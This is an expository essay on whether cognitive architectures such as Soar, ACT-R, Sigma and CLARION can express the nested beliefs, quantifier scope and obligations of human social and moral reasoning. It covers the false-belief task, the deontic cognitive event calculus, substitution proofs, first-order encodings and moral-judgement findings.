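# Why cognitive architectures may lack the expressiveness that human moral and social reasoning needs

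## Cognitive architectures, beliefs about beliefs, and what expressiveness means

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories, data formats and processes that researchers use to build models of many mental tasks. Its expressiveness is the range of claims that its data formats can represent and keep distinct. A group of logicians and cognitive scientists around Selmer Bringsjord, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argues that the best-known architectures are not expressive enough for the way people think about one another. For example, people wonder what a friend believes about a third person, or whether somebody ought to have spoken up given what she knew. The group argues that the architectures have no adequate format for such thoughts. The builders of the architectures have a reply, and several other schools have their own accounts of how one mind understands another.

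### The architectures

The term "architecture" comes from computing, where it refers to the hardware that stays the same when the programs change. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, applied the idea to the mind. The architecture is the fixed structure within which thinking takes place, while what a person does also depends on her goal, task and knowledge. Rosenbloom (2025), in *In Search of Insight*, shortens this to an equation: system = architecture + variations. A modeller therefore has to supply knowledge, in the formats the architecture provides, before it can add two numbers or predict where a child will look for a toy.

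The enterprise reflects an ambition of Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, who complained that psychology had become absorbed in specific issues and had lost sight of the whole mind. In 1990, as Social Science Space (2022) recounts, he proposed that researchers develop unified theories of cognition to bring together all aspects of human thought. The 1989 chapter lists what an architecture has to support: behaving flexibly, pursuing goals rationally, working in real time, coping with a rich and changing environment, using symbols and abstractions, using language, learning from experience, acquiring abilities through development, living autonomously within a social community, and having some self-awareness. Only the criterion about community brings in other people, and the chapter explains it in terms of upbringing and dependence on the group, without mentioning reasoning about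 what others think. Newell and colleagues did not claim that the list was complete. The criteria still give critics grounds for objection, since a theory of all cognition that left out thoughts about other people's thoughts would fail by Newell's own standard.

Four architectures matter most to the dispute. In Soar, which Newell, Laird and Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, rules test the contents of a working memory in parallel, and the system selects one operator, or step, in each decision cycle. ACT-R, John Anderson's architecture from Carnegie Mellon University, also runs on rules, but its retrieval of a stored fact depends on the fact's activation, a number that *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes as the sum of a term for past use and a term for the present context. Sigma, Rosenbloom's successor to Soar, combines symbolic rules with probabilities. Ron Sun's CLARION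 pairs explicit rules with sub-symbolic processing, which uses networks of numerical units that need not individually represent anything. Across the whole field, *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) counted more than 900 projects on 84 architectures.

### The false-belief task

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to oneself and others. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced its classic test, the false-belief task, in 1983. The task checks whether the test-taker can predict how someone will act on a belief that the test-taker knows is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* describes the best-known version, in which a child watches two puppets, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a toy in one place and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the toy. When Sally returns, the experimenter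 asks the child where Sally will look. Four- and five-year-olds have little difficulty and point to the first place, while three-year-olds often point to where the toy is now.

The test works because Sally's belief about the room no longer matches the room. A child who consults only her own picture of the room will answer wrongly, so she needs to keep a separate record of what Sally believes. General intelligence does not explain who passes. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Uta Frith and Alan Leslie gave the task to three groups of children. It was passed by 85% of the typically developing four-year-olds and 86% of the children with Down syndrome, but only 20% of the autistic children, even though the autistic group had a higher IQ than the group with Down syndrome.

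Psychologists disagree about why three-year-olds fail the false-belief task. Perner holds that they do not yet have the concept of a belief that misrepresents the world. Leslie holds that they have the concept but cannot yet suppress the default answer that Sally believes what is true. A computer model that fails could likewise lack the means to represent a false belief, or have the means but fail to override a default.

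In a second-order version of the task, Sally looks back through the keyhole and sees Anne move the toy, but Anne does not notice her. The child is then asked where Anne thinks Sally will look. The right answer is the first place, even though Sally knows the toy has moved. "Anne believes that Sally believes the toy is in the first place" is a second-order belief because it has two levels of belief, Anne's and Sally's. The child's own belief is not counted.

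*A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* describes ACT-R models of both versions of the false belief task, with questions such as where Ayla thinks Murat will look for chocolate. An architecture can therefore handle one belief inside another, at least when the modeller knows the story in advance, so a critic has to show that something more general is missing. Logicians claim that their own tools have this generality. *Logicist Computational Cognitive Modeling of Infinitary False Belief Tasks* reports simulations of the task at any level of nesting, in versions with words such as "every" and "some", using an automated reasoner called ShadowProver.

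### What a language can state, what a machine can compute, and how long it takes

The debate often treats these three matters as one, and a small example helps to separate them. Suppose a language for describing a kennel has names (Rex, Fido, Bella), a few descriptions ("is a dog", "is asleep"), and the words "and" and "not". It can express "Rex is a dog" but not "Every animal in the kennel is a dog", because it has no "every". A user can write "Rex is a dog and Fido is a dog and Bella is a dog", but that stays true when a cat moves in, and someone who knows the kennel's rules but none of its animals could not write the list. Using a faster computer would not make the general claim expressible in this language.

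In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord challenge the builders of Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, who had claimed that their designs were converging on a standard model of the mind. They challenge them to express one law of primary-school arithmetic, that any natural number multiplied by 1 equals itself, in each of the three formats and to prove the versions equivalent. The example also shows how a procedure differs from a statement. A program may correctly multiply any natural number by 1 yet contain no statement of the law. This matters when someone has to think about the law itself, for instance when a teacher notices that a pupil has not grasped it.

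What a machine can compute is the set of answers it can work out given unlimited memory and time. By this measure, cognitive architectures lack nothing in principle. Newell and colleagues make universal computation the central function of an architecture, and all universal machines can simulate one another. Bello and Bringsjord deny that an architecture can therefore represent whatever a programmer can program. By the same reasoning, they argue, a group with a weak logic and a group with a very strong one could each write programs, show that the programs do the same thing, and declare their languages equally expressive. In any case, no general method can decide whether two programs compute the same function.

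This argument is an effective answer to the claim of convergence. It is weaker against a builder who concedes that the native formats are simple and proposes to program a richer language on top of them, much as people run logic software on ordinary computers. Newell and colleagues themselves held that an architecture supports the representation of the external world but does not itself provide it. Much of the dispute depends on whether expressiveness belongs to the formats that come with an architecture or to everything a modeller can build from them.

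Logicians distinguish between what can be stated in a system and what can be inferred in it. *Cognitive Calculi*, a page from Bringsjord's research group, the RAIR Lab, defines a logical system by three parts: a formal language, a set of inference schemata (rules for drawing conclusions) and a semantics, which fixes what the sentences mean. A richer language allows new sentences, but it does not guarantee that the rules will yield the right conclusions from them.

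Even if a machine can represent a problem and has a sure method of solving it, it may need centuries to finish. *Logic and complexity in cognitive science* combines logic with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, and applies both to social cognition, among other cases. More expressive languages generally make reasoning slower, and once a logic has unrestricted "every" and "some", no method can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows. Since Newell's criteria include operation in real time, the designer of an architecture may have good reason to limit what its formats can express.

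### Quantifiers, modal operators and intensional contexts

Quantifiers are words such as "every" and "some" that range over things without naming them. A modal operator, such as "Ann knows that", "Ben believes that" or "it ought to be that", turns a sentence into a new sentence. Because the result is a sentence, another operator can go in front of it. *Strength Factors* (2017) gives the example "John believes now that Mary perceived that it was raining", which puts a perception inside a belief.

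A quantified modal logic has both kinds of expression and allows each to be nested inside the other. This dispute centres on one such logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus from Rensselaer, which adds its operators to a logic of events in time ("deontic" means "to do with obligation"). *Learning Ex Nihilo* (2019) lists operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention, perception, communication and obligation. According to *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017), the calculus belongs to a family that Konstantine Arkoudas and Bringsjord introduced in 2008 to model the false-belief task. Researchers have since used the calculus to formalise moral principles.

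Unlike "and" and "not", operators such as "knows that" can make the truth of a sentence depend on how it describes something. Suppose the night porter is Dr Hale. If the night porter is in the lobby, then Dr Hale is in the lobby. A context is extensional if swapping two descriptions of the same thing, as here, never changes whether the sentence is true. But Ann may know that the night porter is in the lobby without knowing that Dr Hale is, because nobody has told her that they are the same man. "Knows that" therefore creates an intensional context, in which such a swap can make a true sentence false.

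The difference can affect how people act. Bello and Bringsjord imagine that Paul hears his colleagues discuss their preferred choice for the next director without realising that they mean him. He may do nothing. Once he learns that he is the candidate, he may try hard to talk them out of it. A record of the conversation that identified only the man, and not the description under which Paul thought of him, could not explain why Paul acted only later.

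### Four test sentences

Four sentences of rising difficulty make the demands concrete. Ann, Ben and Cara work in a small museum, and Cara locks up at night.

(a) Ben believes the key is in the drawer.

(b) Ann believes that Ben believes the key is in the drawer.

(c) Ann can know that some colleague took the key without knowing which one, which is different from knowing that a particular colleague took it.

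(d) Ann believes that Ben ought to warn Cara if he knows that Cara wrongly believes every visitor has left.

Sentence (a) is a simple version of the false-belief task. A system has to store Ben's belief that the key is in the drawer without treating that belief as true. Sentence (b) puts one belief inside another, so the system must keep what Ann thinks Ben believes separate from what Ben actually believes.

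Sentence (c) has only one operator, but it is harder in a different way because its two halves use the same words in a different order. With K for "Ann knows that" and ∃x for "there is a colleague x such that", the first half includes K ∃x Took(x) and the second is ∃x K Took(x). In the first case, Ann has found the hook empty and the front door locked, and must ask questions. In the second, she has a particular man in mind and can speak to him. A format that stores only "Ann", "knows", "colleague" and "took the key" cannot distinguish these cases.

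Sentence (d) combines all of this with an obligation. It has four operators (Ann's belief, Ben's duty, Ben's knowledge, Cara's belief), a condition and a quantifier, and their order affects the meaning. "Cara wrongly believes every visitor has left" can be true when only one visitor is still in the building. If "every visitor" moves to the front, the sentence means that Cara is wrong about each visitor, so none of them has left. Moving the duty also changes the claim, since Ann could believe that Ben ought to warn Cara even if Ben has never thought about it. The sentence is clumsy, but the situation is ordinary, and most people would know what to think of Ben if he knew and kept quiet.

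### The disputed claim and the camps

The claim in dispute is that human moral and social reasoning is full of thoughts like (c) and (d), that a theory of the whole mind must be able to state them, and that the formats of existing cognitive architectures cannot. Its proponents are somewhat cautious. Bringsjord, Licato and Bringsjord (2016), in *The Contemporary Craft of Creating Characters Meets Today's Cognitive Architectures*, examined what a scriptwriter must specify about two characters in a short story, and sorted architectures into those that have no chance of representing it, those that perhaps can and those that clearly can. They put ACT-R in the middle group and concluded that perhaps only CLARION is expressive enough. The RAIR Lab makes a related demand of robots. If a robot has a duty to help all injured soldiers but finds two and has only one health pack, it must not freeze and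 help neither. The group holds that preventing this takes knowledge "at a high level of expressivity". This example requires a quantifier and an obligation but not a belief about a belief, so it supports only part of the claim.

On one side, then, stand the logicists, who want to describe other minds in a quantified modal logic. *Declarative/Logic-Based Cognitive Modeling*, *Declarative/Logic-Based Cognitive Modeling* (2012)

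## Why nested beliefs are said to need quantified modal logic

In contexts such as "Ann knows that", swapping two descriptions of the same man can turn a truth into a falsehood. The logicists Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Konstantine Arkoudas hold that a formal language with no special provision for such contexts will lead a reasoner from true premises to false conclusions. They add that thoughts about other minds mix "knows" and "believes" with "every" and "some", and that the order of these words affects the meaning. They conclude that a system for reasoning about minds has to be at least as expressive as quantified modal logic. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* presents this conclusion as already shown in earlier work.

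The rival they have in mind is first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics and of much artificial intelligence. It has names, predicates, functions, identity and quantifiers, so it can state the general claim about the kennel that the previous section's toy language could not. But it has no modal operators, so anyone who wants to write "Ann knows that the key is gone" has to use some other part of the language to express knowledge, most obviously a predicate.

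### The substitution proof

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, set out in five lines what goes wrong. In their example, a detective, a, is investigating a stabbing. She knows that the killer is the owner of the knife, but she does not know that Moe, who in fact owns it, is the killer. These facts are consistent. We then treat "knows" as an ordinary predicate K, which relates a person to what she knows just as "owns" relates a person to a thing.

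1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))): premise.
2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)): premise ("¬" means "not").
3. Moe = owner(knife): premise.
4. K(a, Killer(Moe)): from 1 and 3.
5. Contradiction: from 2 and 4.

Line 4 applies the rule of identity. If two terms name the same thing, either may replace the other anywhere. The rule is harmless in "The owner of the knife is tall", but here it wrongly implies that the detective has solved the case. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a machine that reached line 5 could then prove any statement, including that the detective committed the crime. Deleting line 2 would remove the contradiction, but the machine would still wrongly conclude that the detective knows about Moe.

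The group has used the same proof with other stories, including one about a murderer and a gun. In another, from *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2017), an agent knows that a team's manager is its most responsible member but does not know that Moe is the manager.

In first-order logic, a predicate applies to things and cannot take a sentence as its argument, so "Killer(Moe)" in line 4 has to name a thing that the detective can know, such as the proposition that Moe is the killer. "Killer" is then a function that takes a person and returns a proposition. It must return the same proposition for the same person, however anyone describes him. The proof therefore refutes one view of knowledge, in which what someone knows depends only on which people and objects it concerns. A defender of first-order logic will look for more fine-grained inputs to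 the function than persons.

In the kind of modal logic the group wants, K is an operator on sentences, and the rule of identity does not apply inside it. Their theorem prover, ShadowProver, enforces this with a technique they call shadowing. Before it passes a problem to an ordinary first-order prover, it replaces each formula that begins with a modal operator with a single unanalysed symbol. Lines 1 and 2 become something like P and ¬Q, which don't mention Moe or the knife, so line 3 cannot be applied to them. The program then alternates between the first-order prover and the rules for the operators. Those rules allow the substitution only when the detective knows the identity. If she learns that Moe owns the knife, she can combine this with what she already knows and conclude that he is the killer.

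The logic needs a restriction on substitution as well as modal operators. In many textbook systems, a proper name picks out the same individual in every situation, so two proper names for one man can replace each other even after "knows that". Such a system correctly blocks substitution for a description like "the owner of the knife", but it wrongly allows the inference that someone who knows a fact about a man under one name also knows it under his other name.

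An opponent may object that one crude encoding shows little about first-order logic as a whole. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu addressed this objection in their 2012 article "Given the Web, What is Intelligence, Really?" (listed by the RAIR Lab, 2022, as published in *Metaphilosophy*). By their account, the article examines a sequence of stronger first-order schemes for representing knowledge and belief, and these still lead to inconsistency. *Counterfactual Conditionals* makes the slightly more cautious claim that richer schemes can still yield inconsistency "or at least unsoundness" (false conclusions from true premises) if they are extensional.

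The failure of several schemes does not prove that every first-order encoding must fail. No proof could show this, because logicians have encodings that avoid the contradiction. The 2017 paper acknowledges one, described below.

### "Some" on either side of "knows"

The need for quantifiers comes from test sentence (c), which distinguishes knowing that some colleague took the key from knowing of a particular colleague that he took it. Nesting alone does not require quantifiers. Test sentence (b), "Ann believes that Ben believes the key is in the drawer", can be expressed in a propositional belief logic, which has operators for belief and treats "the key is in the drawer" as an unanalysed unit. The substitution proof concerns identity and does not need quantifiers either.

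Suppose Ann's colleagues are Dan, Eve and Finn, and she has ruled none of them out. In every situation consistent with what she knows, one of them took the key, but not the same one each time. So K ∃x Took(x) is true and ∃x K Took(x) is false. The second would be true only if the same colleague took the key in all of those situations.

A propositional logic can imitate this to some extent. Let d, e and f stand for "Dan took it", "Eve took it" and "Finn took it". Then K(d or e or f) differs from K(d) or K(e) or K(f), much as the two halves of (c) differ. This works as long as Ann knows exactly who her colleagues are. If Gus joined the staff this morning without her hearing of it, she can still know that some colleague took the key, because only staff can open the cabinet, but she does not know that it was one of Dan, Eve and Finn. Adding Gus to the list does not help, because Ann, unlike the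 modeller, does not know that these four make up the whole staff.

The modeller could instead use one unanalysed symbol, s, for "some colleague took the key". K(s) is then a fair version of the first half of (c), but the logic does not connect s to d, so Ann could know that Dan took the key and be unable to conclude that some colleague did. With quantifiers, "Someone took it" follows from "Dan took it", and an agent who draws conclusions from what she knows will infer it. The reverse inference is invalid, as (c) requires.

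With two minds there is also a place for the quantifier between the operators. Leaving out the times, the possibilities are:

- ∃x B(ben, K(ann, Took(x))): there is a particular colleague whom Ben believes Ann knows to be the taker.
- B(ben, ∃x K(ann, Took(x))): Ben believes that Ann knows who took the key, though he may have no idea himself.
- B(ben, K(ann, ∃x Took(x))): Ben believes that Ann knows somebody took it, and perhaps no more than that.

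The middle formula expresses the thought behind "Ask Ann, she knows who did it". People often say such things, and the thought tells Ben whom to ask. This example makes a stronger case for quantified modal logic than the stabbing does, because to state it a language must place a quantifier inside the scope of one person's belief and outside the scope of another's.

This freedom raises a problem that the philosopher W. V. Quine pressed in the mid-twentieth century. An ordinary rule of logic lets us infer from a statement about a described thing that there is such a thing. Applied to line 1 of the substitution proof, the rule gives ∃x K(a, Killer(x)), which means that there is someone whom the detective knows to be the killer. But she has no suspect and knows only that the killer owns the knife.

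In 1962 Jaakko Hintikka, who founded the modern logic of knowledge, proposed allowing the step only if the detective also knows who the owner is, that is, only if ∃x K(a, x = owner(knife)). The rule for "every" that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord print has no such condition. If a reasoner applied it without restriction inside "knows", the rule would allow the faulty step and erase the difference between the halves of (c). The repair is well known, but the case shows that a language can express a distinction that its rules do not preserve.

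### The deontic cognitive event calculus

Every object in the calculus has a type. Agents are people or machines, and moments are points in time. Events happen at moments, and an action is an event that an agent brings about. A fluent is a condition that can hold at one moment and not at another, such as the key being in the drawer. Modellers can add their own types, for instance "colleague" as a kind of agent, so that ∃x can range over colleagues only.

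The event calculus is a first-order theory of change built on top of the types. holds(f, t) means that condition f holds at moment t, and happens(e, t) means that event e occurs at t. Events can initiate or terminate a condition, and clipped(t1, f, t2) means that an event terminated f between t1 and t2.

The modal operators apply to formulas of this theory. K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows at time t that φ, where φ can be any formula, including one that begins with a quantifier or another operator. B, P, D and I work the same way for belief, perception, desire and intention. C(t, φ) means that φ is common knowledge at t, and S(a, b, t, φ) means that a tells b that φ. The operator for obligation has a more complicated form. The false-belief task uses five rules.

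| Rule | Form |
|---|---|
| Perceiving gives knowing | From P(a, t, φ), infer K(a, t, φ) |
| Knowing gives believing | From K(a, t, φ), infer B(a, t, φ) |
| What is known is true | From K(a, t, φ), infer φ |
| Common knowledge gives knowing | From C(t, φ), infer K(a, t1, φ) for t or any later t1, and likewise K(a, t1, K(b, t2, φ)), to any depth |
| Beliefs extend to their consequences | If a believes certain premises at t1 and φ follows from them, infer B(a, t2, φ) for t1 or any later t2 |

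No rule derives φ from B(a, t, φ), so agents can hold false beliefs. But the first and third rules together imply that agents perceive only what is true. A modeller who wants a character to fall for a conjuring trick therefore has to give her the mistaken belief directly, without a perception behind it. No rule derives knowledge from belief either, and Peveler and colleagues state that knowledge in the calculus cannot be broken down into belief plus something else. Under the last rule, agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which no human does.

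Most modal logicians explain an operator such as K by means of possible worlds, as in the account of Ann's three colleagues above. On this approach, a person knows something exactly when it is true in every world that person has not ruled out. The Rensselaer group rejects this approach and defines an operator's meaning by the rules for using it in proofs. This makes the calculus easy to extend, because a new operator needs only suitable rules. It also means that a mistake in the rules is a mistake about the meaning of "knows", with no separate model against which to correct it.

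### Deriving the false-belief answer

Arkoudas and Bringsjord (2008) analyzed the task in *Toward Formalizing Common-Sense Psychology* by combining ideas from the event calculus with a logic of what several agents know. They implemented the result as an interactive theorem prover. They cared more about having a machine produce proofs, using rules that a person might plausibly follow, than about proving theorems about the logic.

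The following reconstruction uses the rules in the table and adds an assumption at step 5. Sally puts the toy in the basket at t1 and leaves at t2. Anne moves it to the box at t3, and Sally comes back at t4.

1. Sally sees herself put the toy in the basket: P(sally, t1, happens(put, t1)), where "put" abbreviates the action.
2. She therefore knows that this happened, and so she believes it: B(sally, t1, happens(put, t1)).
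3. It is common knowledge that putting a thing in a basket makes it be in the basket. Sally believes this too, and so she believes that her action put the toy there.
4. It is also common knowledge that a condition, once it holds, continues until some event ends it.
5. Sally believes that nothing has moved the toy since: B(sally, t4, ¬clipped(t1, in(toy, basket), t4)).
6. From steps 3 to 5, B(sally, t4, holds(in(toy, basket), t4)).
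7. Sally wants the toy, and people look for a thing where they believe it is. She will look in the basket.

The modeller's own record contains holds(in(toy, box), t4) throughout. This does not contradict step 6, because Sally's belief stays inside the operator.

The derivation depends most on step 5, which none of the five rules supplies. Sally saw nobody move the toy, but lacking a belief that it moved is different from believing that it did not. The event calculus normally fills such gaps by assuming that only the listed events took place. Applying that assumption to the full list gives the wrong answer because the list includes Anne's move, so the modeller has to apply it to the events that Sally is aware of. Step 5 must also be a belief, because replacing B with K would make it true that nothing moved the toy, and the toy would end up in two places.

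The formalism has more trouble modeling how Sally revises a false belief. Suppose that at t4 she expects the toy to be in the basket when she opens it at t5. The rule for belief carries this expectation forward to t5, when she sees that the basket is empty. She now has contradictory beliefs, and since she believes whatever follows from them, she believes everything. A child would change her mind instead. To model this, the calculus needs defeasible reasoning, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. The RAIR Lab's publication list includes a 2022 paper on intensional defeasible reasoning.

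The second-order task reuses the same derivation. Anne sees that Sally sees the toy go into the basket, which is written P(anne, t1, P(sally, t1, happens(put, t1))). In the calculus, it is common knowledge that perceiving implies knowing and that knowing implies believing, so Anne can apply these rules to Sally. The rule for common knowledge also gives Anne knowledge about what Sally knows. Steps 1 to 6 can then be repeated within Anne's beliefs, with step 5 becoming a belief Anne has about Sally. The conclusion is B(anne, t4, B(sally, t4, holds(in(toy, basket), t4))). Sally may be watching through the keyhole, but this doesn't affect Anne's reasoning because Anne hasn't noticed her.

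Test sentence (b) has the same shape:

B(ann, t, B(ben, t, holds(in(key, drawer), t)))

Without the outer operator, this is sentence (a). The two halves of (c) are K(ann, t, ∃x happens(action(x, take(key)), t′)) and ∃x K(ann, t, happens(action(x, take(key)), t′)), where t′ is the time when the key is taken.

Peveler and colleagues used the calculus for a meeting room fitted with microphones and displays. Like Sally, someone who steps out of a discussion may come back and act on a belief that the others have since abandoned. The room's software is supposed to detect this and alert her. Its planner accepts goals such as making Jack believe that Jill believes there is one block on the table.

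### Concepts, possible worlds and quoted sentences

The best technical objection is only to the conclusion. First-order logic failed in the substitution proof because the function "Killer" took persons as its input, but the function can take other kinds of input.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed in 1979 to treat concepts as objects alongside the things they are concepts of. Here moe stands for the man and MOE for the concept of him, while owner(knife) stands for the person who owns the knife and OWNER(KNIFE) for the concept of the knife's owner. The detective's knowledge becomes K(a, KILLER(OWNER(KNIFE))), and she lacks K(a, KILLER(MOE)). Line 3 of the proof is still moe = owner(knife), because Moe is the owner. But MOE and OWNER(KNIFE) are different concepts of the same person, so line 4 no longer follows, even though the rule of identity applies without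 restriction and every formula is first-order.

McCarthy's method can also express sentence (c). The first half becomes the claim that Ann knows a proposition built from the concept of existence. The second becomes the claim that there are a colleague x and a concept X of x such that K(ann, TOOK(X)). But the modeller must specify which concepts count. Otherwise "whoever took the key" would qualify, and Ann would know who took the key merely by knowing that somebody did. Switching to concepts therefore does not remove the difficulty that Hintikka's condition addresses in modal logic.

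Another encoding makes possible worlds into objects. Logicians call it the standard translation. Every predicate and every changeable description gets an extra place for a world, and "a knows that φ" becomes "φ holds in every world v that a has not ruled out". Where R(w, v) means that the detective, in world w, has not ruled out v, and w0 is the actual world, the three premises are:

1. ∀v (R(w0, v) → Killer(owner(knife, v), v))
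2. ¬∀v (R(w0, v) → Killer(moe, v))
3. moe = owner(knife, w0)

The identity in line 3 is about the owner in the actual world, but line 1 is about the owner in each world v, so the identity does not permit a substitution in line 1. Two worlds are enough to show that the premises are consistent. If Moe owns the knife and is the killer in the actual world, Ned owns it and is the killer in the other, and the detective cannot tell which world she is in, then all three lines are true.

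The two halves of sentence (c) translate as "in each world that Ann has not ruled out, there is a taker" and "one person is the taker in all of those worlds". First-order logic distinguishes these as easily as it distinguishes "everyone has a mother" from "someone is everyone's mother". The translation preserves all the valid inferences of the usual quantified logics of knowledge, provided that first-order axioms can describe the relation R.

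Common knowledge is an exception because its standard definition involves chains of "she knows that he knows" of any finite length, and first-order logic cannot define "any finite length" in general. The published rule in the Rensselaer calculus is weaker than this definition. It only lets a reasoner infer each finite chain from common knowledge, and first-order axioms can state that.

The group is unlikely to welcome this encoding, because it distrusts possible worlds. *Counterfactual Conditionals* notes that some philosophical accounts of what worlds are have turned out to be inconsistent. But the translation doesn't require such an account, only a collection of objects and a relation between them, and the two-world model of the stabbing supplies both.

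The remaining encoding treats what the detective knows as a sentence, meaning a string of symbols. "Killer(owner(knife))" and "Killer(Moe)" are different strings, so even if Moe is the knife's owner, one cannot be substituted for the other. This treatment is simple, but in 1963 the logician Richard Montague proved a serious limit on it. A language that can describe its own sentences and do a little arithmetic can form a sentence L that amounts to "Ann does not know L". Suppose that whatever Ann knows is true, and that she knows whatever the theory can prove.

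1. If Ann knows L, then L is true, and so she does not know it.
2. Therefore she does not know L.
3. This is just what L states, so the theory has proved L.
4. Ann knows whatever the theory can prove, so she knows L, which contradicts step 2.

Both suppositions hold in the calculus without paradox because K applies to a formula that the modeller has already built, and no formula can be part of itself. This gives operators a real advantage over careless quotation, but quotation can be used carefully. In 1986 Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque showed that the principles about knowledge become consistent again if they apply only to the quoted counterparts of sentences that a modal language could have expressed, a restriction that excludes L.

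### What remains of "needs"

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord themselves describe two ways of doing modal reasoning with a first-order prover. The first treats modal operators as ordinary predicates, which is fast but leads to the inconsistencies of the substitution proof. The second writes all the modal proof rules into first-order logic, so that formulas become objects and the prover works like a programming system that follows the rules. They call this method accurate but "excruciatingly slow", and they use shadowing to get the same accuracy faster. If the slow method is accurate, then first-order logic can represent the reasoning, and the objection to it is its slowness. *Counterfactual Conditionals* likewise allows for alternatives, saying that "other sufficiently expressive" intensional systems would also prevent the contradiction.

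The claim that reasoning about minds needs quantified modal logic is therefore too strong if it means that nothing else can express the thoughts. The substitution proof supports the weaker requirement that a system must record how a person thinks of something as well as what the thing is. Sentence (c) shows that the system must also track whether "some" falls inside or outside each person's knowledge, and "Ask Ann, she knows who did it" shows this even more clearly. Every successful first-order encoding meets these requirements by using concepts, worlds or quoted sentences instead of operators. The modal notation is more compact and closer to English, and it avoids Montague's paradox without special precautions. These are good reasons for an engineer to choose it, but they do not show that a mind must contain it.

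The encodings have an advantage with claims that quantify over what people know or say, such as "Ann knows something about the key that Ben doesn't" and "Everything Cara told the police was false". A language that already treats propositions as objects can state such claims directly, though it then needs safeguards against sentences like L. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the version of the calculus in their paper does not support quantification over formulas. Claims that quantify in this way are common in gossip and testimony, so a critic who faults cognitive architectures for what they cannot express must also fault this version of the calculus.

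People who build cognitive architectures can meet the weaker requirement without adding modal operators, but they still have to show where their formats store the difference between Moe and the detective's idea of the knife's owner, and how a rule could distinguish "she knows someone did it" from "she knows who did it".

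## What moral judgement adds to the demand

A modeller who records only what Sally believes can explain why she looks in the basket, but can't judge whether Anne did wrong by moving the toy. To judge Anne, people also ask what she was trying to achieve, whether she would have moved the toy with Sally watching, and whether she had a duty to leave it alone. Moral reasoning, at least in its more careful forms, needs statements of these kinds, which the false-belief task does not require.

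### What people's verdicts depend on

Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, separated what an agent believes from what she causes. In one story, Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee, believing that it is sugar or that it is poison. Either belief may be true or false, which gives four versions: a harmless act, an accident, a failed attempt to harm and a successful one. Participants condemned agents who believed they were doing harm even when no harm followed. The researchers also measured activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region that earlier work had linked to attributing beliefs. They report that it responded to all four versions, and most strongly to failed attempts.

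People therefore consult an agent's beliefs when they judge her. But to identify the failed attempt, a model needs only one belief (Grace thinks the powder is poison) and one fact (it is sugar). Test sentence (a), about Ben and the key, already requires that much. The brain measurements suggest where this processing happens but not what format it uses.

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) compared how consequence, causation, belief and desire affect different types of verdict. Whether people call an act wrong depends mainly on what the agent believed and wanted, while blame and punishment depend much more on the harm. *Mental states* (Kupfer, 2026) describes two reasons, identified by later research, why harm has this effect. When harm is severe, people infer greater carelessness, and they set stiffer penalties even after allowing for carelessness. Young (2011) points out that in the accident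 case Grace both poisons her friend and is mistaken about the powder, so a harsh verdict on her may be a response to her mistake. Someone who thinks "she ought to have known" is judging that Grace had a duty to know.

Moral verdicts can in turn affect judgements of intention. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman who starts a programme purely for profit. The chairman knows the programme will harm the environment in one version and help it in the other, and in both he says he does not care. When the programme did harm, 82% of readers said he harmed the environment intentionally. When it helped, 77% said he did not help it intentionally. In a second experiment, 42 people read about a lieutenant who sends soldiers into or out of the line of fire, and the results were similar: 77% said the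 harm was intentional and 70% said the help was not. Across both experiments, blame for the harm averaged 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6, and praise for the help averaged 1.4.

Some psychologists attribute the effect to the breaking of norms in general, and others to how people interpret the word "intentionally". Either way, Knobe's result constrains an architecture's order of processing more than its language. An architecture that always determined what the chairman intended before evaluating what he did would not reproduce the effect. The language only needs to allow a rule about intention to depend on whether a side effect is bad.

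### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, concerns acts with both good and bad effects. In *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state it in five clauses, which make different demands on a language.

| Clause | What a language needs to state it |
|---|---|
| 1. The act is not forbidden | An operator for obligation |
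| 2. Its good effects outweigh the bad by more than a set amount | Numerical values for effects |
| 3. The agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad | An operator for intention, and quantifiers over effects |
| 4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones | A relation of means to ends |
| 5. The agent would rather be in a different situation and not have to act | Desire, and a counterfactual inside a belief |

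Philosophers often illustrate the doctrine with a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one case, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In another, he can stop it only by pushing a heavy man in front of it. Five people live and one dies in both cases, so clause 2 cannot separate them. Clause 4 does, because the death on the side track contributes nothing to the rescue, while the pusher needs the man's body on the rails. A reasoner that stored only a list of effects and their values could not tell the two cases apart.

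The pusher might protest that he intended the man's body to stop the trolley but did not intend the man to die. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and it arises because "intends that", like "knows that", creates an intensional context. A reasoner that freely swapped descriptions of the same act inside an intention would conclude that the bystander also intended to kill, since his turning the trolley is also his killing the man on the side track. But if it never swapped them, it would have to accept the pusher's excuse. Modal operators prevent the mistake about the bystander, but they do not settle which further effects the pusher must count as intending.

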